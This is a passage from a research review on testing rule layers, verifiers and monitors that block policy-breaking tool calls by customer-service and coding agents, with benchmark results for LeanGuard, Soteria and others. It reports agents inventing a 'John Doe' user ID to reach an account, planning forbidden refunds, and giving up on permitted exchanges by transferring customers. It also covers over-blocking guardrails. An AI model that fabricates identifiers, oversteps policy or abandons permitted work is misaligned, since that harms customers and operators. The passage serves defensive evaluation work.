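Naagarajan and Streif apply the same idea to methods that locate the faulty step in a failed run. On their data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right in 67–96% of cases. They recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best rule of this kind. Six of ten published results on the Who&When benchmark were clearly better than that rule.

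### Held-out tasks and quiet tasks

A sound test uses tasks that played no part in wording the rules or setting their numerical limits. A developer who tries several limits on repetition on the test tasks and reports the best one has fitted the monitor to the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* avoids this by choosing the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data and keeping it fixed for the test.

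The held-out tasks should also differ from the original tasks in ways that matter in practice. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones. On WebArena, successful runs did so more often than failed ones, presumably because exploring a website involves going back. A limit on repetition learned from coding runs would therefore tend to flag successful web runs.

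The test also needs tasks on which no rule should fire. Without them, a rule layer that blocks nearly everything gets a high score. Sankar and colleagues ran their rule layer with read-only permissions on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of those harmless tasks required changing a record. Telecom tasks rarely did, and there the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before, while the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

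*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack with at least one related request that the policy allows. In one attack, a user tries to get a refund sent to a new gift card without the required approval. In the matching task, the refund goes to a gift card already on the account. An agent gets credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to its success on the matching tasks, so an agent that refused every request would score zero. Two defences tested in the paper reduced failures under attack but did not consistently improve this score.

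Measuring false blocks takes many tasks on which no rule should fire, because good rules rarely block anything on them. If a rule layer blocks none of 100 valid actions, its true false-block rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 valid actions with no false blocks.

Where rules also send messages to the agent, the test needs a control for the interruption itself, such as FIRE's sham.

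### Repeated runs

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so one run per task can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, in data covering 60,000 runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a test needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs of each version, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required.

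The task success rates in the LeanGuard test give the misleading impression that explaining refusals does harm. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that explained which rule the call had broken. With the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, task success was 71.2% with explanations and 75.9% without, but each task ran only once per condition. The agent solved 43 tasks only in the condition with bare refusals. In 35 of those, the agent in the other condition never received a refusal, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

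Rules that a model or search program derives need a second kind of repetition. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) separates two sources of variation in the score of something a method produces, such as a harness. If the harness *A* has true quality *Y*(*A*), then one test gives the score

*Ŷ*(*A*) = *Y*(*A*) + ε,

where ε is noise from that test, with variance σ². If the method runs again from the start, it will produce a different harness, and the true quality will vary too, with variance τ². A single score of a newly derived harness therefore varies by σ² + τ². Testing one harness many times reduces only the σ² part. That is enough to decide whether to deploy that harness. To show that a method derives better rules than an engineer writes, the method has to derive several rule sets.

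### Checking what the rules read

A correctly written rule can still be applied to the wrong data. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that uses coded rules and a contract listing permitted values to check information as one agent passes it to another. In two episodes of its benchmark, the rules were switched on but did not match the state they were supposed to check. The system gave the same verdict every time, as designed, but the rules either had no effect or raised false alarms.

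Elina does not disclose the configuration method, but an insurance workflow provides an example of such a mismatch. The contract listed the payout expected for a valid claim. When agents correctly denied a claim and paid nothing, the rule compared the zero payout with the expected one and reported an error.

The test's own scoring hid many of these faults. In three of the six workflows, the scoring program gave full marks whenever the system halted a run early, on the assumption that it had caught one of the errors planted by the test. After publication, Elina read all 94 halts. In 45, the system had stopped a planted error, in 13 it had stopped a real error that nobody had planted, and in one it had properly referred a case it couldn't decide. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work:

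| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| State left over from earlier runs triggered the strictest checks, which looked for the source of each value in the wrong place | 22 |
| The rule treated a valid empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing data | 8 |
| The rule compared a correct denial with the payout for a valid claim | 4 |
| The rule read transaction counts as tax rates | 1 |

The first version of the paper reported that the checks improved work in all six workflows. When Elina counted unjustified halts as failed work, the results in four of the six were worse than with no checks. In the hospital workflow, an apparent gain of 12.4% became a loss of 60.8%.

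Proving that the checker is correct doesn't remove this risk. Sankar and colleagues used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that LeanGuard allows a call only if the formal policy permits it. The proof assumes that a separate component, the adapter, reports the state of the database accurately. Faults in the adapter caused 72 of the 1,702 blocks by LeanGuard.

False alarms at least leave a record, whereas a rule that reads the wrong field may never fire. Elina lists five reasons for a rule's silence:

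- The test never creates the error that the rule is meant to catch.
- An earlier rule stops the run first.
- The agent corrects the error itself.
- The rule reads the wrong data.
- The action is valid.

Only the last is evidence that the rule works on valid actions, and the log looks the same in several of these cases. Elina recommends testing each rule on realistic data before taking a lack of blocks as a sign that it works. For the refund rule, a developer could open order 1128 in a copy of the live shop, propose a refund for order 1182, and confirm that the rule blocks it for the stated reason. The same refund should then go through from the page of order 1182. If the shop later renames the field that holds the order number, repeating both checks would reveal the fault before a customer finds it.

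## What the agent does after a block

A rule that blocks a refund click on the wrong order page prevents a bad payment, but the customer still has no refund. The agent may now do one of several things:

- Correct the action, by opening the right order and clicking "Refund" again.
- Repeat the same click.
- Make a different mistake, such as opening a third customer's order.
- Give up and tell the customer that a refund is impossible.
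- Hand the customer over to a person.

Only the first completes this task without human help. But if the shop's policy forbids the refund, the agent should explain the refusal or hand the case over.

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents on desktop and web tasks, found that agents recovered from a substantial share of their mistakes without intervention. The median recovery took two steps, and the slowest took 78.

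Recovery rates depend on what counts as a recovery. *Wink* (2026), which corrects coding agents, reports a 91% recovery rate after a single intervention, but it counts an agent as recovered if the same misbehaviour does not return, whether or not the agent completes its task.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, examined whether blocking unsafe actions leads agents to complete tasks safely. They used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each ran in three versions:

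- In the baseline, the harness ran every tool call immediately.
- In Triad, one model played three roles. A planner chose the next step, an actor proposed the call, and a verifier approved or rejected it.
- Triad-Safety also put the company's policy rules in the verifier's prompt.

The verifier was a model, not a set of coded rules. After a rejection, the actor received the verifier's criticism and tried again. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the harness let the third one through. Each version attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

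The benchmark counts a task as successful if the final database is correct. A separate script searched the runs for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, changing data without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up details such as an invented user ID. A success counted as safe only if the run had no violations.

| Model and domain | Successes: baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety | Safe successes: baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety |
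|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The paper's main finding is that in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

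The table doesn't show that blocking made tasks fail. Overall success with a verifier was never more than 3.4 percentage points below the baseline. Safe success never fell, though it was already close to zero without a verifier. The clearest drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, some of which went to the planner.

### Violations that the verifier approved

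Sah and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents that can't find a compliant alternative after a rejection. Judging by their figures, violations that the verifier missed seem to have mattered at least as much. About 290 of the runs with a verifier succeeded but contained a violation. The harness forced a rejected action through in only 28 runs, and one of those succeeded, so nearly all the violations in the successful runs apparently came from actions the verifier had approved.

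Invented identifiers made up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail. In one baseline run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool gave it access to an account. The verifier would not have prevented this, because its prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a user.

One proposal is a coded check that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The check would also have to accept identifiers typed by the customer, or customers could not log in with a user ID.

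### Recovery after a rejection

GPT-OSS-20B completed the task after 8 of 25 safety rejections (32.0%) in the airline domain and after none of 3 in retail. These samples are too small to compare the two domains. The airline result is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 52%. If the true rate in retail were also 32%, the agent would still fail after all three rejections about 31% of the time.

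The eight airline recoveries are also counted as successes based only on the final state of the database. In the main results, this model had at most one safe success across all its airline runs with a verifier. If the recoveries come from those runs, at least seven of them contained a violation.

A larger comparison covers all 1,980 runs with a verifier:

| Events in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
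| No rejection or tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection alone was associated with only slightly lower success. The rejection may not have caused even this difference, because harder tasks probably produce more rejections and more errors.

After a first rejection, the agent's next proposal passed more than 95% of the time. In the 28 runs that reached the limit, all three rejections had the same reason, so extra attempts would probably not have helped. In a separate retail experiment, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80, made no difference. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly found that most computer-use agents recovered less often when they were allowed more recovery steps.

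In one recovery that the benchmark counted as a success, a customer demanded a refund for a flight they said they had booked ten hours earlier. The airline's record showed a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier, without insurance. The agent planned to cancel and refund it anyway, but the verifier rejected the plan and recommended transferring the case to a person. The agent then explained the policy, kept to it when the customer objected, and made the transfer.

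In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades. The evidence comes from one study on one benchmark, which gives no confidence intervals for the 94% and 5% figures, and they found no independent replication. They describe the verifier tax as enforcement reducing the rate of safe success, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

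Dantas and colleagues also suggest that blocking might lead to further failures because refusals may be rare in a model's training data. A blocked agent could then be in an unfamiliar situation where one mistake leads to another. They present this as a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tested it.

### Reason Less, Verify More

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking can raise task success. Their four coded gates for the airline tasks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate by 12.4 points and GPT-5.2's by 10.4.

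The improvement came mainly from tasks where a gate blocked something:

| Model | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 with a block | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24 without a block | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 with a block | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 without a block | 76.9% | 74.4% |

GPT-4o mini also became more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

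The agent did not always recover after a correct block. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them on three of the tasks where they blocked a call.

The gates did not help where the tools already rejected forbidden changes. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the shop's own tool would have accepted. On BFCL, another benchmark of tool use, a gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions blocked nothing in 200 tasks, because the agent made other kinds of errors.

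The gain also depends on how often agents attempt forbidden actions. On eight airline tasks chosen because they provoke such attempts, GPT-4o mini gained 30 points instead of 12.4.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference may come from how the blocked action would have changed the final database. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong even if the agent does everything else correctly. Without gates, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent errors of this general kind, where the final database was wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

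If the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, a block can be enough for the task to succeed, with no recovery by the agent. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the cancellation gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, while each version without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

The violations in *The Verifier Tax* were often different. An agent that invents a user ID and then makes the right change still produces the correct database, so blocking the invented ID can't improve its score. The block lowers the score if the agent never obtains the real ID. The two studies could therefore get different results even if their agents recovered equally well.

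The feedback also differed, because the gates gave a reason based on the database, whereas the verifier's criticism came from a model that sometimes mistook permitted identity checks for changes to data. A mistaken reason could lead the agent away from a correct step. But Reddy and colleagues did not test their gates without the explanations, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the block.

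Task length may matter because a longer run is more likely to contain both a rejection and an unrelated error. It probably explains little of the difference between the two studies, since both used airline customer-service tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

Recovery also depends on what the agent has to change. In 42 of the 50 sales negotiations that Shi and colleagues ran with their rule layer, the agent recovered from a block and reached a valid agreement. A seller can often reword an offer immediately, but an agent that needs a customer's ID has to wait for the customer to provide it.

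### How LeanGuard explains a denial

In their test of LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with denials that gave reasons, using five models and 278 tasks from τ²-Bench. The reasons consisted of the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Domain | No rule layer | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
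|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Denials without reasons lowered overall success by 3.8 points (p = 0.007). Denials with reasons lowered it by 1.8 points, but both this drop and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. These results are better evidence that blocking can reduce task success than those in *The Verifier Tax*, although Hong and colleagues found no reduction with their coded checks.

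Almost all of the loss came from retail. The shop's tools already enforce many of their own conditions, so LeanGuard had fewer harmful changes to prevent there. One of LeanGuard's retail rules was also stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, some of which may have been valid.

The 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped fall into these categories, with some calls in more than one:

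| Reason for stopping the call | Calls |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked authority, for example because the customer had not confirmed | 572 |
| The call was invalid, usually because the tool belonged to the customer's device | 551 |
| An earlier step was missing or out of order | 411 |
| The policy ruled out the action | 313 |
| The action did not fit the current state | 157 |
| The component that reads the database failed | 72 |

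After the 1,613 denials based on the policy, the right next step was to use a different tool in 534 cases, complete an earlier step in 298, change the argument values in 252 and get the customer's approval in 185. In the other 344, the agent had nothing to correct because the action was already done or was not allowed at all.

After a denial without a reason, the agent's next attempt at the action repeated the same call and was denied again in 30% of cases. Giving a reason reduced this to 22%. Agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 34 of 620 cases without a reason (5.5%) and 48 of 526 with one (9.1%). These completion rates understate how often agents responded well, since some denied actions should never have gone ahead.

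About three-quarters of the recovered actions were in runs that completed the task. Agents that received a denial but never recovered the action completed about 35% of tasks. Both figures varied little with the kind of denial, so giving a reason for the denial seems to help by making recoveries more common.

### Repairing the call

The harness can also work out the correction itself. LeanGuard includes a search that tries a short list of edits to a denied call and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. Suppose 60 of an account's budget of 100 is already spent, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The search can reduce the amount to 40 if the task permits a smaller purchase.

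The search found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, taking a median of two milliseconds. Sixty-four of the repairs changed the refund to go to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded denials, so no agent received these repairs. For 22 of the 88 denials, the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many of the repairs would have been useful, though agents that find the correction may also be better at the rest of the task.

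A repaired call can satisfy the policy and still not be what the customer wants. For example, a customer who asked for a refund to a gift card may not want it sent to an old credit card. The rule's author has to decide which changes the harness may make without asking.

Other systems help the agent during the run. *MENTOR* (2026) names an exact call that the rules would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call. *MENTOR* reports that agents under other guards often stalled. One of those guards used a model as a judge. The judge could see the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so agents kept proposing the same call and receiving the same explanation.

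*AgentVisor* (2026) returns a structured message containing the failed check, the broken rule, the reason, the constraints on a new attempt, and the part of the user's goal that the agent may still pursue. The agent revises the call only once before executing it.

Agent-C, a system covered in the review by Dantas and colleagues, guides the model towards a compliant call while the model is still writing it. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

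### How Soteria shows the remaining steps

A single suggested call may not be enough if the agent has lost track of the whole procedure. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the agent a plan that shows which steps remain. The system works as follows:

1. A model turns the policy into formal rules, and people correct them.
2. For each request, a model writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, otherwise refuse".
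3. A program checks that the plan can't get stuck or break a rule. If the check fails, the model revises the plan, up to a fixed number of times.
4. During the run, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart. When a tool reports that the booking is 26 hours old, the harness removes the cancellation branch.
5. A monitor checks every proposed call against the rules, whether or not the agent is following the plan.

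In an example from the paper, the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the customer has already flown part of it. The monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing check. The agent runs the check, finds that no flights have been flown, and proposes the cancellation again. This time the monitor allows it. In the default mode, the agent may depart from the plan, for instance by looking up a second reservation for the customer, as long as it breaks no rule.

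He and colleagues tested Soteria on the airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer work with files, documents and command lines. These are the results for two of their four models:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria, all without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
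| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

There were no violations because the monitor enforced the same rules that defined a violation. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

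Claude Opus 4.6 improved so much in retail partly because the guardrail kept it from giving up. Without a guardrail, it transferred the customer to a person in 23 tasks that required a change to the database. In one of them, it made 11 lookups for an exchange, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. With the plan, it completed the exchange.

One comparison isolates the effect of blocking for agents that already had a plan. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks both with and without the monitor, but with the monitor off, it completed only 38% of the tasks without breaking a rule. GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate rose from 54% to 60% with the monitor. Blocking did not lower either agent's completion rate in these tests, though each version attempted each task only once.

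The plan's advantage over an ordinary rule layer is less certain. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, where Soteria had fewer attempts at planning, it completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for rules written in AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. Soteria also writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the average cost of an airline task with this model from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.
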